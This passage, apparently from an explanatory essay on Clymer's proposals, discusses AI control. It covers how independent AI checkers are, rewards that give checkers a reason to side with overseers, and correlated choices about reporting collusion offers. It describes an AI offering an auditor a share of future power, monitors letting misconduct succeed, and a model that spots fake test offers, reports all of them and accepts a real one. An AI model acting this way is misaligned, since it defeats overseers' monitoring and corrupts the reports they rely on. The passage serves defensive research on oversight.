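The checker also needs to be independent of the system it checks. Developers can partly measure this by planting faults and recording which ones each checker misses. Suppose two checkers each miss ten faults out of 100. If they have only one missed fault in common, they seem to fail independently. If they have nine in common, the second checker adds very little. This test works only for the kinds of fault that developers think to plant.

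Finally, the checker needs a reason to side with its overseers. Clymer considers an AI system that offers a human auditor a share of its future power. The auditor would probably refuse, because she could lose her job and reputation, already has a decent life and can't be sure the AI would keep its promise. An AI checker that its developers plan to replace next month may have much less to lose.

He suggests promising AI systems a share of the benefits from AI, paying them for catching misconduct, and keeping records so that later systems can reward them. This would work only if the systems wanted the rewards and believed the promises. They would also need different goals from the systems they monitor, because otherwise they might gain more from letting the misconduct succeed.

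Similar checkers may also make the same choice about whether to report misconduct. If ten checkers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of reporting an offer to collude, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will. If they all decide alike, the chance is 30 per cent.

A rival company's best model might be capable enough and more independent than a copy, though Goel and colleagues' results suggest it could still share many of the same blind spots. Its overseers would also need to know whether it would report an offer to collude. They could test this by secretly sending it fake offers and counting how many it reported, but if it could recognise the fakes, it might report every one of them and still accept a real offer.
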